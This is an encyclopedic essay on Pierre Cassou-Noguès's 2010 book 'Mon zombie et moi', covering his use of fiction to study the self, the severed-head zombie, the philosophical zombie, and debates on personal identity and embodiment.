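# Pierre Cassou-Noguès's "Mon zombie et moi" (2010): fiction as a way of studying the self, the mind and the machine

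## What is the book, and who is the zombie in its title?

*Mon zombie et moi. La philosophie comme fiction* ("My Zombie and I: Philosophy as Fiction") is a book by the French philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès about what the self is and where it is. The Paris publisher Seuil published it in 2010 in its series "L'Ordre philosophique", at about 340 pages. Cassou-Noguès approaches the self through stories, some from literature and some his own, and holds that such stories can give knowledge of the self as well as illustrate a theory. The zombie of the title, who comes from one of these stories, is a decapitated person whose head stays conscious and goes on moving the body from a distance. In English-language philosophy, a "philosophical zombie" is instead an imagined being physically identical to a human but without experience.

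Cassou-Noguès, born in Tunis in 1971, studied mathematics and philosophy at the École normale supérieure in Paris from 1991 to 1996 and defended his philosophy thesis in 1999. He was a research fellow at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, from 2001 to 2011, and published *Mon zombie et moi* in 2010, shortly before becoming a professor at Université Paris 8. His early work was on the history of philosophy in France around Jean Cavaillès, Gaston Bachelard and Michel Foucault, which he says led him to the role of imagination in concepts. Two books from 2007 point towards the zombie book: *Les démons de Gödel*, on logic and madness in the logician Kurt Gödel, and *Une histoire de machines, de vampires et de fous* ("A Story of Machines, Vampires and Madmen"). He describes his approach as "a conceptual use of fiction".

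Cassou-Noguès words the book's question as "What and where am I?" in *My Zombie and I*, the English page about it on his website. Philosophers call this "I" the subject, meaning the one who has experiences and can speak of them in the first person. The "what" half of the question has a long history, and Cassou-Noguès goes back over some of the classical answers, Descartes's above all, before asking whether I am a person or a machine. The "where" half is less usual. Several of the book's stories make it hard to answer as most people would, by pointing to their body or perhaps to a spot behind their eyes.

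Christophe Béal's review, *La fiction, outil philosophique* (2011), describes the book as philosophy *through* fiction more than philosophy *of* fiction. Cassou-Noguès says little about the academic debates over what fictional characters are or whether fictional worlds exist. He reads stories and asks what they imply about the self. He draws on classic literature by Edgar Allan Poe, Guy de Maupassant and Gérard de Nerval, and on science fiction and related work by H. G. Wells, Arthur Conan Doyle, Olaf Stapledon and Philip K. Dick. He also invents his own cases, asking whether he can literally lose his head, be invisible or untouchable, live inside a painting, or consist of several pieces.

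Cassou-Noguès treats philosophers' own works in the same way. He reads Descartes's *Meditations*, in which the narrator doubts everything until only the certainty of his own thinking remains, as "a fiction, comparable to a science-fiction novel" (p. 74, quoted by Béal). Chapter 7 covers John Locke's theory of personal identity and the debates that followed it. Chapter 8 discusses the stories philosophers have told when asking whether a thinking machine is conceivable.

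Locke's theory illustrates why Cassou-Noguès finds stories in the middle of philosophy, since it centres on a fable. Philippe St-Germain retells it in *L'exode des cerveaux* (2020), an essay on tales of transplanted brains and one of the few later works to discuss *Mon zombie et moi*. The soul of a prince, carrying the memory of the prince's life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has gone. Onlookers see the cobbler, but Locke maintains that the person is the prince. In 1963 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replaced the soul with a brain. In his version, surgeons remove the brains of two patients, Brown and Robinson, and by mistake put Brown's into Robinson's skull. The survivor gives his name as Brown, recognises Brown's family and knows nothing of Robinson's life. Shoemaker expected most people to conclude that the survivor is Brown.

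### The severed head

The story that opens chapter 1 is one of Cassou-Noguès's own. His website has an English translation of the chapter titled "Losing One's Head", which is meant literally. The account here follows Béal's one-sentence summary of the plot.

The story starts with a decapitation, but the head remains conscious and continues to direct the separated body, which carries out actions as before. Béal does not mention a mechanism, such as nerves or a radio link, or say whether the head can feel what the body's hands are touching.

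The change is gruesome but small. The character has the same consciousness as before, the same body and the same control over it. Only the neck is gone, so the head and the rest of the body are no longer guaranteed to be in the same place.

That makes it unclear where I am. Suppose, extending Béal's summary, that the head sits on a shelf at home while the body walks to the baker's. I am on the shelf if I am where I see and hear from, but at the baker's if I am where I act. I could also be in both places, stretched across the town, which is odd, though it is hard to say what is wrong with the idea. Before the decapitation nobody needed to choose between these answers, because seeing and acting happened within a couple of metres of each other. Choosing the shelf because the brain is there relies on knowing something about brains, and a person could know where they were long before anyone knew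 what a brain was for.

The severed head also differs from the cases of Locke and Shoemaker. The prince and Brown each acquire someone else's body, and the puzzle is who the resulting person is. The severed-head story has one person with one body throughout, so the remaining question is where that person is.

The character still has part of a body, a head with eyes, ears and a mouth, and it has kept the use of its limbs. This matters because Cassou-Noguès later concludes that I cannot imagine myself without some minimal body.

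Cassou-Noguès kept working on the problem of location after the book. His article *Where am I?* (2012) moves from the philosophy of mathematics to that of fiction. He begins with Cavaillès, whose criticism of philosophies built on consciousness gives him a way to situate the mind but not the subject. He takes the question of the subject from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's reading of Descartes, tries to situate that subject with a cosmological hypothesis inspired by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and finally turns to fiction for an answer. The severed head is therefore one of several approaches he has taken to the problem, some of which use more conventional philosophical tools.

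### The philosophical zombie

The other zombie comes from the English-language philosophy of mind. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who did most to make it famous, defines it in *zombies on the web* as a creature "physically identical to a normal human being" that completely lacks conscious experience. Philosophers often say that there is nothing it is like to be a zombie. If someone steps on its foot, the usual signals run up its nerves, and it winces and complains in the usual words, but it feels no pain.

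The creature's lack of experience makes no difference to what it does. It can describe its own states and turn its attention from one thing to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003), some zombies would even spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagines a twin of himself who matches him molecule for molecule, lives in identical surroundings and has no inner life.

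Keith Campbell's *Body and Mind* (1970) described an "imitation man" that is much the same as a zombie. The British philosopher Robert Kirk introduced the word "zombie" in two 1974 papers, "Sentience and Behaviour" and "Zombies v. Materialists", and presented zombies as a counterexample to physicalism, the view that everything is physical. For a long time afterwards philosophers hardly used the word, though by Chalmers's account they wrote a good deal about a similar case, a system that works as a human does but lacks the felt qualities of experience. *The Conscious Mind* then made zombies a standard topic, and in it Chalmers used their possibility to argue against materialism. By that time Kirk had rejected this kind of argument. In *Zapping the Zombies*, an article for general readers, he grants that the idea that zombies could exist seems to make sense, and then asks whether it really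 does.

### Two figures with one name

The two zombies are nearly opposites, since one has a mind separated from most of its body and the other has a whole, working body but no experience.

| | The book's zombie | The philosophical zombie |
|---|---|---|
| Body | In two parts, with the head at a distance from the rest | Whole, and physically identical to a human's |
| Experience | Present: the head is conscious | None |
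| What moves the body | The conscious head, from a distance | The same physical processes as in a human |
| What an onlooker would notice | A body going about without its head | Nothing unusual |
| Where it comes from | A story by Cassou-Noguès (2010) | Kirk (1974), then Chalmers (1996) |

An English-speaking philosopher who sees the title "my zombie and I" on a book about the self will very likely think of Chalmers, who writes of "my own zombie twin", and expect a book about whether such a twin is possible. The possessive encourages this misreading because it suggests two beings, a conscious one and its unconscious copy. Cassou-Noguès's opening story has one character in two parts, rather than a person and a copy.

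In the French title, "I" could be the head and "my zombie" the headless body I steer. Béal uses "zombie" for the whole decapitated character, including the head. This usage is safer because it leaves open where the "I" is.

Neither Béal's review nor Cassou-Noguès's page about the book mentions Kirk, Chalmers or the philosophical zombie. This is only weak evidence that the book doesn't discuss them, since a chapter on thinking machines would be a natural place to do so and a short review could easily leave that out. But neither account suggests that Cassou-Noguès meant his title as a reply to the English-language debate, and the contrast set out above is an inference from the two definitions, not a claim he makes.

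He more likely found the word in folklore. Kirk describes the zombies of Caribbean tradition as corpses that magic causes to walk and work, and compares them to marionettes controlled by a magician. Chalmers describes the Haitian zombie as a normal person whom a sorcerer has transformed by spell or potion and enslaved, and who seems above all to lack free will. The headless body in Cassou-Noguès's story is rather like these zombies, because it walks and works at the direction of a will that is somewhere else, but here the sorcerer and the slave are the same person. The flesh-eating zombies of film are a less likely model, and Béal regrets that the book leaves cinema out.

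Some psychologists and neuroscientists also speak of a "zombie within", which is different from both figures. They mean the large part of human activity that goes on without awareness. Chalmers mentions work by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale on brain pathways that lead from visual input to movement without conscious seeing. This could reasonably be called "my zombie", since it belongs to me and acts without my awareness. The severed head, however, is conscious and directs the body.

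The two main figures can be used to ask different questions. With the philosophical zombie, everything about the body is fixed, and the question is whether all of this could go on with nobody feeling it. With the severed head, experience is assumed from the start, and the question is where it is located. A reader can take the head's point of view and imagine watching from the shelf as their own legs carry the rest of their body out of the door, but can't do the same with the philosophical zombie, which by definition has no point of view.

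As far as anyone knows, neither creature could exist. A head does not survive on its own, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of nature probably rule out his zombies. Both philosophers still draw conclusions from their creatures, but they use different tests. Chalmers asks whether the description of a zombie is free of contradiction, while Cassou-Noguès asks whether a reader can go along with the story. His working hypothesis, in a sentence that Béal quotes from page 34, is that narrative fiction, the kind that people write and tell, "determines the possible".

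## How can a story show what is possible?

Cassou-Noguès starts from the story to determine what is possible, whereas most people would say that a thing is possible or impossible before anyone writes about it. His fullest explanation is in the foreword to *La ville aux deux lumières* (2009) ("The City with Two Lights"), a book of philosophical stories that he wrote in 2005. He writes there that what I can imagine is what I can tell myself as a story, or read in a story that I go along with. If I take an interest in the characters and follow their adventures, their situation is possible, even if it seemed absurd to me on the first page.

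Readers can go along with a story (*adhésion* in French) without believing it. Readers of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man* credit its hero with a life and an experience of his own, though they don't think that he existed or that any chemical could make a man transparent. Cassou-Noguès concludes that a philosopher who analyses experience has to take such characters into account, whether or not they are scientifically possible.

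This test would be useless if every story passed it. In *Synhaptic Sensibility* (2020), a chapter he wrote in English for the collection *Affective Transformations*, Cassou-Noguès insists that only some stories work. Those that work, at a certain time and place, mark out the possible, and he thinks that metaphysics describes the possible rather than reality. He accepts the odd consequence that, as a metaphysician, he could make up his examples, or lie about them, as long as they worked as stories.

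### Varying one's own experience

Cassou-Noguès argues, in a passage that Béal quotes from page 279, that a story about someone else can teach me about myself because I can put myself in the zombie's place by varying my own experience. I change some features of that experience, but only as far as I can still imagine living it. In the severed-head story, I take away the neck and keep the rest.

Such variations separate the contingent features of experience, which could have been otherwise, from the necessary ones. Cassou-Noguès gives the example of sight in his 2009 foreword. I can imagine having eyes of another colour, or transparent eyes with no colour, so the colour is contingent. I can imagine moving my viewpoint to the ceiling or the far side of the street, but I can't imagine seeing from no point of view, so having a point of view is necessary.

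Cassou-Noguès gets a stranger result when he applies the same procedure to the Earth. Readers know that the Earth is round and solid, but they also accept stories about a flat Earth, or a hollow one with landscapes inside. He therefore counts the Earth's roundness as an accident of our experience. He accepts the geology but argues that nothing in our present experience shows that we are standing on a globe.

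He adapted this technique from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which is the study of experience as people live it. Husserl's version is called "eidetic variation", from the Greek *eidos*, a form or essence. I might look at a table and imagine changing its colour, size, material and number of legs. However I change it, I still see it from one side at a time, and I can't imagine seeing it from every side at once. What stays the same through every variation belongs to the essence, in this case the essence of seeing a physical object.

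Cassou-Noguès calls his method only a "quasi-phenomenology" (p. 168), or "metafiction" (p. 340), because it works through fiction. Husserl also valued examples from art and poetry, so using stories is not in itself a break with him. But a story needs language, and Cassou-Noguès accepts in the foreword that his method can never get back to an experience that came before language, which some phenomenologists hoped to describe. His results also depend on what readers will accept, whereas Husserl sought essences that hold at all times.

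In the foreword, Cassou-Noguès also uses fiction to study things that never appear in experience. He thinks the "I" is one of these. Sentences come to mind, my heart beats and my head aches, but I never come across anything further that is me. He compares the philosopher's position with that of the geometer in Immanuel Kant's philosophy, who can't discover that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles just by thinking about the concept of a triangle. The geometer has to draw one, add a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, and read the answer off the figure. A story about the "I" is supposed to work like this figure. The comparison is somewhat generous to stories, since everyone who follows the geometer's construction gets the same answer, and two readers of a story may not. Cassou-Noguès has nevertheless kept the idea, writing in his presentation of the 2026 edition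 of *La Ville aux deux lumières* that without fictions some concepts "would spin their wheels".

### Possible worlds and thought experiments

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of possibility in recent philosophy, and it is very different from Cassou-Noguès's. Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way that some world really is. His worlds are as real as ours, but nothing that happens in one can affect another. On this view, donkeys could have talked because in some world they do. Béal points out that for Cassou-Noguès, a story starts from the reader's experience and alters it, so it is not a report from a separate world of this kind.

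The two views therefore disagree about whether the possible can change, though Béal does not say so. On Lewis's view, a novelist cannot add or remove possible worlds. If the possible is what readers can accept in a story, it can grow when somebody writes a new kind of story, and it could also shrink.

Cassou-Noguès also wants more from stories than philosophers usually get from thought experiments. Béal gives an example from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined that the whole world had been annihilated except for one man, and asked what this man would have left to think about. One can read the survivor as a teaching device that illustrates a thesis Hobbes could have stated without him. Cassou-Noguès would instead learn from the story itself, by finding out which versions of it readers can accept.

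St-Germain took up this approach in his essay on transplanted brains. He describes the usual attitude as treating the story as a means of reaching a thesis, and reverses it by following the wandering brain first and the theory second. He borrows both the hypothesis that fiction determines the possible and the word "metafiction" from *Mon zombie et moi*. But he does not want to settle the debate on personal identity, while Cassou-Noguès draws conclusions about the self. In another essay, *La philosophie contaminée par le fantastique*, St-Germain names the book as a precedent for looking for the fantastic inside philosophy, in cases such as Descartes's evil genius and Hilary Putnam's brain in a vat.

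Pezzano and Gualeni separately reached a similar position in *How to Do Philosophy with Sci-Fiction*, where they argue that a work of fiction can itself be academic philosophy. Cassou-Noguès's own method, however, has received little discussion. According to MDWiki's *Pierre Cassou-Noguès*, the philosopher Pierre Macherey discussed two of Cassou-Noguès's books in 2008, but this was two years before *Mon zombie et moi* came out.

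### The invisible man and the intangible man

The book's main example of a story that fails is that of a man who can touch without being touched. Béal mentions him briefly alongside the invisible man, who sees without being seen and whom readers easily accept. Cassou-Noguès develops the comparison in *Synhaptic Sensibility*, citing the 2010 book for the claim.

Griffin, the physicist in Wells's *The Invisible Man* (1897), finds a chemical process that makes him completely transparent. By the laws of optics he ought to be blind, because light would pass straight through his retinas. Readers still accept that he can see, because they can imagine walking down a street and seeing everyone while nobody sees them, which is not so different from watching people from behind a curtain.

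Now suppose that a man could touch in the way that Griffin sees. If I shook hands with him, he would feel my hand and I would feel nothing. But it is hard to see how he could hold my hand, or press it, without my feeling his. The French novelist Maurice Renard tried to write such a story in 1912, in *L'homme au corps subtil* ("The Man with the Subtle Body"). His physicist becomes untouchable, but loses his own sense of touch as a result and turns into a kind of ghost.

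Cassou-Noguès considers some examples that resemble Griffin, but in each case the toucher lacks Griffin's power. Ordinary ghosts can't be touched, but they can't touch anything either. The risen Christ forbids Mary Magdalene to touch him, but he is still solid. An ant can walk over my arm without my feeling it, but only because my skin is not sensitive enough, just as I might miss a distant figure because I am short-sighted. The same reply would apply to a dentist touching a numbed gum.

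He concludes that touch has a reciprocity that sight lacks. I can see without being visible, but I can't touch without being tangible.

Science can't explain the difference between the two stories, which counts in favour of the method. Griffin's working eyes are as impossible as the other man's hands, yet readers accept only the eyes. Something other than scientific knowledge must be guiding them, and the way touch and sight feel to us is a good candidate.

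The evidence that no such story exists is weaker. Cassou-Noguès says that if one were as famous as Wells's novel, we would know about it. The film *Ghost* (1990) comes close. People walk through its dead hero, but he learns to push objects and hit his enemies, who cannot hit back. Audiences accepted this. The film doesn't quite refute the claim, because the people he hits feel the blow, but it shows that a storyteller can make touch less reciprocal than the handshake suggests.

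### When the possible changes

For Cassou-Noguès, what readers can accept depends on their experience and on a "structure of the imaginary" (p. 270), which changes over time. The possible is therefore "mobile", and any metaphysics drawn from it is provisional (p. 41).

Cassou-Noguès sketches such a history of invisibility in the 2020 chapter. Plato told of a shepherd, Gyges, whose ring made him invisible. Herodotus told of another Gyges, who hid in a bedroom to watch the queen undress, but she caught sight of him. Painters, especially seventeenth-century Dutch ones, usually chose Herodotus's version. Cassou-Noguès suggests that cinema turned attention back to the transparent man when James Whale's 1933 film showed Griffin unwrapping his bandages with nothing underneath. He thinks that people in the digital age dream of being intangible instead, in the sense of leaving no traces.

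Technology also affects touch directly. Descartes described a blind man who feels the road through his stick. The stick lets him touch at a distance, but if he hits a passer-by, the passer-by can grab it and pull. Suppose we cut the stick in two and use a radio signal to carry the vibrations from the far end to the handle. The blind man still feels the road, but pulling on the far end no longer affects his hand. Once a machine can code touch as information, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed, an engineer can send the signal in only one direction.

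In the summary of his 2022 book, *The Bene-Veillance of Machines*, Cassou-Noguès applies this to museums. Some have devices that let a visitor feel an antique vase without risk of breaking it or cutting a finger on its chipped rim. "I touch while being intangible", he writes. This sounds like what he had called unimaginable in 2010. He connects the two himself in the 2020 chapter, where he argues that technology interrupts the reciprocity he had found in touch. He does not say that the earlier claim no longer holds, though this can be inferred from his remark that the possible is mobile.

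The vase is not a very good counterexample. A vase feels nothing, so the visitor has not done to it what the intangible man was supposed to do to me. One could also object that the visitor touches only the device, which presses back like anything else. Cassou-Noguès answers this second objection by comparing a device that works well to a pair of glasses, which I perceive through without noticing them. But he admits that none of his examples gives a character exactly as intangible as Griffin is invisible.

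Ten years after "Mon zombie et moi", Cassou-Noguès wrote most of the story that he had thought nobody could write. Denis Diderot reported that a blind man, asked whether he would like to have eyes, said he would just as soon have long arms. Cassou-Noguès imagines giving this man flying hands that he steers by thought, so light that they can settle on a stranger's face like butterflies. The stranger might notice a plastic butterfly but could not touch the man.

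The zombie is an awkward case for the rule about touch. If his body shakes my hand while his head is somewhere else, I have touched his hand, but it is less clear that I have touched *him*. Whether he counts as intangible depends on where he is, which is the question the story was supposed to help answer. So the rule can't be entirely independent of a view about the self.

A careful version of the 2010 claim still holds. In 2020 Cassou-Noguès limits it to touch and vision "as we naturally experience them", and gloves and radio links don't affect that narrower claim. But "necessary" then means something like "necessary for people with our bodies, equipment and stories", which is weaker than Husserl would have wanted.

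### Objections to the method

A reader's acceptance of a story may depend on habit or on the writer's talent, and neither seems to have much to do with what is possible. Invisible men are familiar from a century of novels and films. Perhaps readers would accept an intangible man too if a writer like Wells told his story. Cassou-Noguès can accept the point about habit, since he already ties the possible to a time and place. His best defence against the point about talent is that he doesn't rely on single stories. He describes the analysis of experience as a fiction spread out like a fan, with many other possible stories around the one the philosopher tells.

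The American philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a similar precaution, as St-Germain explains. Dennett treats a thought experiment as a machine with adjustable settings. If a small change to a character or an event makes the intuition disappear, the story may have done little more than support its author's initial thesis. For the handshake, this would mean rewriting it many times, with different people and kinds of contact, to see whether it always fails.

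Even then, a success would show more than a failure, because one good story is enough to establish that readers can accept a situation, while a hundred bad ones show only that nobody has yet written a good one. This is a problem for Cassou-Noguès, because all his claims about what is necessary rest on failures.

Talented writers can also get readers to accept too much. "Sylvan's Box", a 1997 short story by the logician Graham Priest, is about a box that is empty and also has something in it, and readers can follow the plot easily. Cassou-Noguès could reply that nobody can imagine *living* the experience of looking into that box, so it fails the condition on page 279. This seems right, but it means that going along with a story isn't a sufficient test of what is possible.

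Another worry is that stories create the problems they are supposed to solve. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many philosophical questions come from taking words out of their ordinary use. When G. E. Moore said he knew for certain that "this is a hand", Wittgenstein replied that the question of whether one knows it hardly arises outside philosophy. Béal reports that Cassou-Noguès, on page 338, describes Wittgenstein as inventing extraordinary situations to show how out of place our problems are in ordinary ones. Cassou-Noguès draws the opposite lesson, that the problems make sense in the extraordinary situations.

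Cassou-Noguès makes a good observation in his 2009 foreword about why Moore picked a hand. No philosopher asks how I know that my stomach is mine, but hands drum on tables without our intending it, and there are many tales of hands that no longer belong to anyone, such as Guy de Maupassant's "La main d'écorché" ("The Flayed Hand"). For Cassou-Noguès, such images lead philosophers to ask how I know that my hand is mine. Wittgenstein could agree, and add that the question is flawed because it comes from such images. Béal raises the same doubt when he asks whether problems that grew out of fictions might be only products of our imagination.

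Cassou-Noguès could reply that a problem can come from the imagination and still concern a situation that I can imagine living through. This shows that the question makes sense for a man whose hand has started to crawl about by itself, but not that it makes sense for Moore, whose hand was behaving normally. Béal also doubts that Cassou-Noguès and Wittgenstein are opposed, since several of those who brought literature back into French philosophy, by treating it as a source of moral knowledge, see themselves as Wittgenstein's heirs.

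Béal also objects that a book on the self that prefers stories about severed heads to Marcel Proust and Henry James will find only some of the problems there are. Those stories can, however, vary things that a realistic novel has to leave alone, such as whether I am all in one place. In the foreword, Cassou-Noguès says he uses popular fiction because its images are as familiar to us as the triangle is to the geometer. His material there is the title character of Herman Melville's *The Confidence-Man* and the gentleman burglar Arsène Lupin, two characters who have worn so many faces that they no longer have one of their own. But none of this is a reason to leave Proust out. How a person can remember a former self and hardly recognise it is also a question about what I am, and a reader can vary that experience without imagining any change to the body.

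The absence of film is harder to defend. Cassou-Noguès has since worked on several films, and he discusses Whale's *The Invisible Man* and Paul Verhoeven's *Hollow Man* (2000) in the 2020 chapter. If he is right that cinema changed how people imagine an invisible man, a study of literary stories alone can't explain why readers today accept the character so easily.

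## What does the book conclude about the self?

Cassou-Noguès uses this method to reach two conclusions about the self. The first, a historical one, is that modern pictures of the subject took shape "by and in fictions", in Béal's words. The second is that a story can take away much of my body, but not all of it.

On his website, Cassou-Noguès says the book develops a theory of "imaginary figures". The French word *figure* can mean a character, a face or a drawing in geometry, and all three meanings suit his idea. A figure of the subject is, roughly, a character who shows what a self would be if it were, say, a mind without a body, or a memory that could change bodies.

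### Descartes's narrator

On Cassou-Noguès's reading, the *Meditations* describe "a possible situation" from which "a certain figure of the subject" emerges (p. 74, quoted by Béal). A powerful deceiver may be tricking the narrator about everything, including his own hands and eyes. The narrator can't be wrong that he exists, since he has to exist to be deceived, and he concludes that he is a thing that thinks. Nobody is in this situation in ordinary life, but imagining it lets the narrator suppose that he has no body and ask what is left.

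Pierre Gassendi, one of the first critics of the *Meditations*, thought that Descartes should simply have said which of his beliefs were uncertain, and that the pretence was unworthy of a philosopher's candour. Descartes replied that a false supposition can help to bring out a truth, as when geometers add new lines to a figure. Cassou-Noguès similarly compares a story to a geometer's triangle. But by the Sixth Meditation, Descartes has regained his belief in his body and no longer needs the story of the deceiver, whereas for Cassou-Noguès the thinking "I" still depends on it.

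The *Meditations* have a plot that can be retold. The Académie de Versailles, a French education authority, has published versions by school pupils alongside Descartes's reply to Gassendi. In one, René finishes an apple, puts his cutlery in the dishwasher and tells his mother that much of what he has learnt is false. Cassou-Noguès had already borrowed the form in *Une histoire de machines, de vampires et de fous* (2007), which has chapters titled "Méditation 2" to "Méditation 6", matching Descartes's total of six.

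Calling the *Meditations* a fiction raises a problem. A character in a novel can say "I think, therefore I am" and still not exist, so if Descartes's narrator is only a character, his certainty doesn't prove that he exists. The argument works only when readers go through it in the first person and find that they can't doubt their own existence either. Cassou-Noguès can accept this, because his method already asks readers to treat a story as a variation on their own experience. But the certainty then comes from the readers' own thinking, and the story only gets them to notice it.

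### Locke's prince

Descartes's narrator knows that he exists now. Locke asked what makes someone the same person from one day to the next, and answered with the story of a prince whose soul enters a cobbler's body. Suppose the prince ordered a murder on Monday and his soul wakes in the cobbler's body on Tuesday. The man who wakes remembers giving the order, so he should answer for it, but not for the cobbler's debts, even though he now has the hand that signed for them. Locke makes him "accountable only for the prince's actions" in the passage that opens *Être soi-même le même à ses propres yeux* (2011). For Locke, he is the same *person* as the prince but not the same *man*, because a man is a living human body and this one is the cobbler's. Locke was thinking of the resurrection, and wanted the dead to come back as the same persons even if their new bodies were not quite the old ones.

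Chapter 7 of *Mon zombie et moi* argues that Locke's theory "opens paths" for literature and raises problems that call for new philosophical fictions (p. 209). Béal names Shoemaker and Derek Parfit among the philosophers in the later debate, and St-Germain traces some of its steps. Shoemaker's thought experiment replaced the soul with a brain, and in 1967 David Wiggins imagined dividing the brain in two. Parfit developed the idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He supposes that my body is dying, and so are the brains of my two brothers, who look just like me. Surgeons put half of my brain into each brother. The two people who wake up both remember my life and believe that they are me. They can't both be me, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival.

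Locke could not have raised this problem with his own story, because nobody expects a soul to be divided in half. Here the new story did produce a new question (p. 209). In *Les mains d'Orlac* (1920), one of St-Germain's literary examples, a pianist receives a criminal's hands and fears that they are changing him. Its author, Maurice Renard, also wrote the novel about the untouchable man.

This history supports the claim that stories influenced the direction of the debate. It gives less support to the stronger claim that the modern idea of a person was formed in a story. Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and he does so several paragraphs before he introduces the prince.

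### The argument for minimal embodiment

Béal reports that the subject readers can accept in stories is neither the one described by reductive materialism, which holds that a mind is nothing more than physical processes, nor one without any body. He quotes the main reason from page 294, where Cassou-Noguès writes that "I cannot rid myself of a minimal embodiment", because I need it to give an account of my experience. Set out in steps, with the links filled in, the argument runs:

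1. A situation is possible for me only if I can tell it as an experience that I could imagine living.
2. To tell an experience in this way, I need some kind of body.
3. So I cannot tell a situation in which I have no body at all.
4. Such a situation is therefore not possible for me, and I cannot imagine myself without any body.

The second step could be about the act of telling, which takes a mouth to speak or a hand to write. Curt Siodmak's novel *Donovan's Brain* (1943), which St-Germain discusses, is a good example. A scientist keeps a dead millionaire's brain alive in a tank, and the brain gradually takes possession of him. The novel is the scientist's journal, so the brain can tell its story only by using somebody else's hand.

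The step could also be about what the story contains. If I tell you what I lived through, I have to put myself somewhere, with some things in front of me and others out of reach. Even a ghost drifts down a particular corridor and sees it from where it is. On this reading ghosts have a body, but a very minimal one. The more minimal it is, the closer Cassou-Noguès comes to Descartes, who could surely have allowed his thinking thing a point of view. The sentence on page 294 doesn't specify how much of a body is enough.

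The argument rules out a bodiless self but does not by itself rule out reductive materialism, since a materialist also thinks that I need a body. The case against materialism has to come from the stories in which I keep my identity while my body changes. In her chapter *What Am I?* (2016), Jenann Ismael argues that if I can imagine having a different brain and body while remaining myself, there is a *prima facie* case that "I" doesn't mean "this body" or "this brain". She adds that imagining such changes doesn't show that they are physically possible. A materialist could also reply that people can imagine lightning without electricity, even though lightning is electricity.

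Cassou-Noguès is partly protected from this reply because his metaphysics is only about what is possible. He can accept whatever neuroscientists find about the brain and still deny that the "I" of our stories is a brain. His *Lire le cerveau* ("Reading the Brain", 2012) similarly warns against identifying the *cogito*, Descartes's "I think", with the brain, according to a review in La Vie des idées (2012). The reviewer complains that he never says who is tempted to do so.

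His position also differs from both sides of the current debate on personal identity. Cleeveley (2024) describes this debate as one between Lockeans, who think a person would go wherever their transplanted brain went, and animalists, who think each of us is a human animal. For Cassou-Noguès, the subject needs a body, but not always the same one, and apparently not a whole one.

### Being a subject and telling a story

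A follower of Descartes could grant that telling requires a body but deny that this shows the self requires one. An astronomer needs a telescope to report on a distant moon, but the moon would exist without the telescope. Descartes says that "I am, I exist" is true whenever I pronounce it or conceive it in my mind, and conceiving it doesn't seem to require a mouth. The example of the severed head might even support the Cartesian view, since Descartes argued that cutting off a foot or an arm takes nothing away from the mind.

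Cassou-Noguès's best reply is to ask how the Cartesian knows that a bodiless thinker is possible. Descartes would answer that he clearly conceives of himself as a thinking thing without a body. But the narrator of the *Meditations* begins by sitting beside a fire in his dressing gown, with a sheet of paper in his hand, and only *supposes* that he has no body, so the story is still told by someone who has one. Locke also leaves out the experience of being without a body. He writes that the prince's soul enters the cobbler's body "as soon as deserted by his own soul", and doesn't mention what it was like in between.

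Readers may be more willing to accept a bodiless self than this suggests. Medical Xpress (2024) reports the psychologist Iris Berent's view that people are natural dualists, whose cognitive bias makes them see minds as separate from bodies. If she is right, readers should readily accept a bodiless narrator, but it would be unclear what their acceptance proved, since it might only reflect that bias. Cassou-Noguès could answer that the spirits people readily accept can usually see, speak and be in a room, so they still have the thin kind of body.

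A more serious worry is that the result comes from the way he tells the stories. St-Germain describes two cases by the British philosopher Bernard Williams that show how this can happen. In the first, A and B exchange memories, and a scientist will then torture one of the two bodies. Most people think that each person goes with their memories, so A should want the torture to fall on A's old body. In the second, a surgeon tells *me* that he will torture me tomorrow, after wiping out my memories. I am still afraid, as though I would stay with my body. The operation is much the same, but people reach the opposite verdict when the story is about "me" instead of "A". Mathieu Menier, whom St-Germain also cites, suspects that first-person stories assume a continuous "I" from the start. They may also assume a body, because a narrator who says "I saw" and "I went" is already somewhere and able to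 perceive.

So the argument shows more about what it takes to describe experiences than about what it takes to have them. It could still be about what it takes to be a subject, if a subject is defined as someone who can speak of their experiences in the first person. But by that definition, a newborn baby, who feels hunger but can't say so, is not yet a subject, and the argument doesn't show whether something could have experiences without a body.

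Béal thinks this conception of the subject contains nothing fundamentally new, and that the method matters more. He doesn't name any predecessors, but Maurice Merleau-Ponty had made the body central to the French philosophy of experience by 1945. Cassou-Noguès's page describes his theory as "original". Both judgements can be right if the novelty is in how Cassou-Noguès reaches the theory, since Merleau-Ponty starts from perception and Cassou-Noguès from what a person needs to tell a story.

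### Dennett's brain in a vat

Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?" is a much better-known story about a mind at a distance from its body. According to the MIT Press Reader, Dennett made up the first version in 1976 while driving to give a talk, and he published the story in his collection *Brainstorms* in 1978. The comparison is this report's own, since neither Béal nor Cassou-Noguès's page mentions Dennett's story.

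The narrator, also called Dennett, has to recover a warhead from deep under Tulsa. Its radiation damages only brains, so surgeons remove his and keep it in a vat in Houston, connected to his nerves by radio. After the operation he goes to look at it. He believes his thoughts are happening in the vat, but when he tries to think "here I am, suspended in a bubbling fluid", he can't. As far as he can tell, he is standing outside the vat, looking in.

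Dennett considers three answers. He might be where his body is, but philosophers' brain-transplant stories suggest that a person can leave their body behind. He might be where his brain is, but if he robbed a bank in California, having his brain locked up in Texas would hardly feel like prison. Or he might be wherever his point of view is. This sounds better, but people who operate remote-controlled metal hands in a sealed chamber can feel as if they were inside it, and it seems extravagant to say that they have travelled there. He eventually decides that he is in two places at once, and the question becomes less important to him as this answer comes to seem truer.

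The severed head contains both the brain and the eyes, so readers who place the character on the shelf can't tell whether they are going by the brain or the eyes. Dennett separates the two by leaving the eyes in the body, and his narrator feels that he is where the eyes are. Together, the stories suggest that people locate themselves more by where they see from than by where their brain is. Touch could complicate this. Ismael asks what would happen if someone saw from one place and felt things in another, and a severed head whose distant fingers could feel the warm bread would be in that position.

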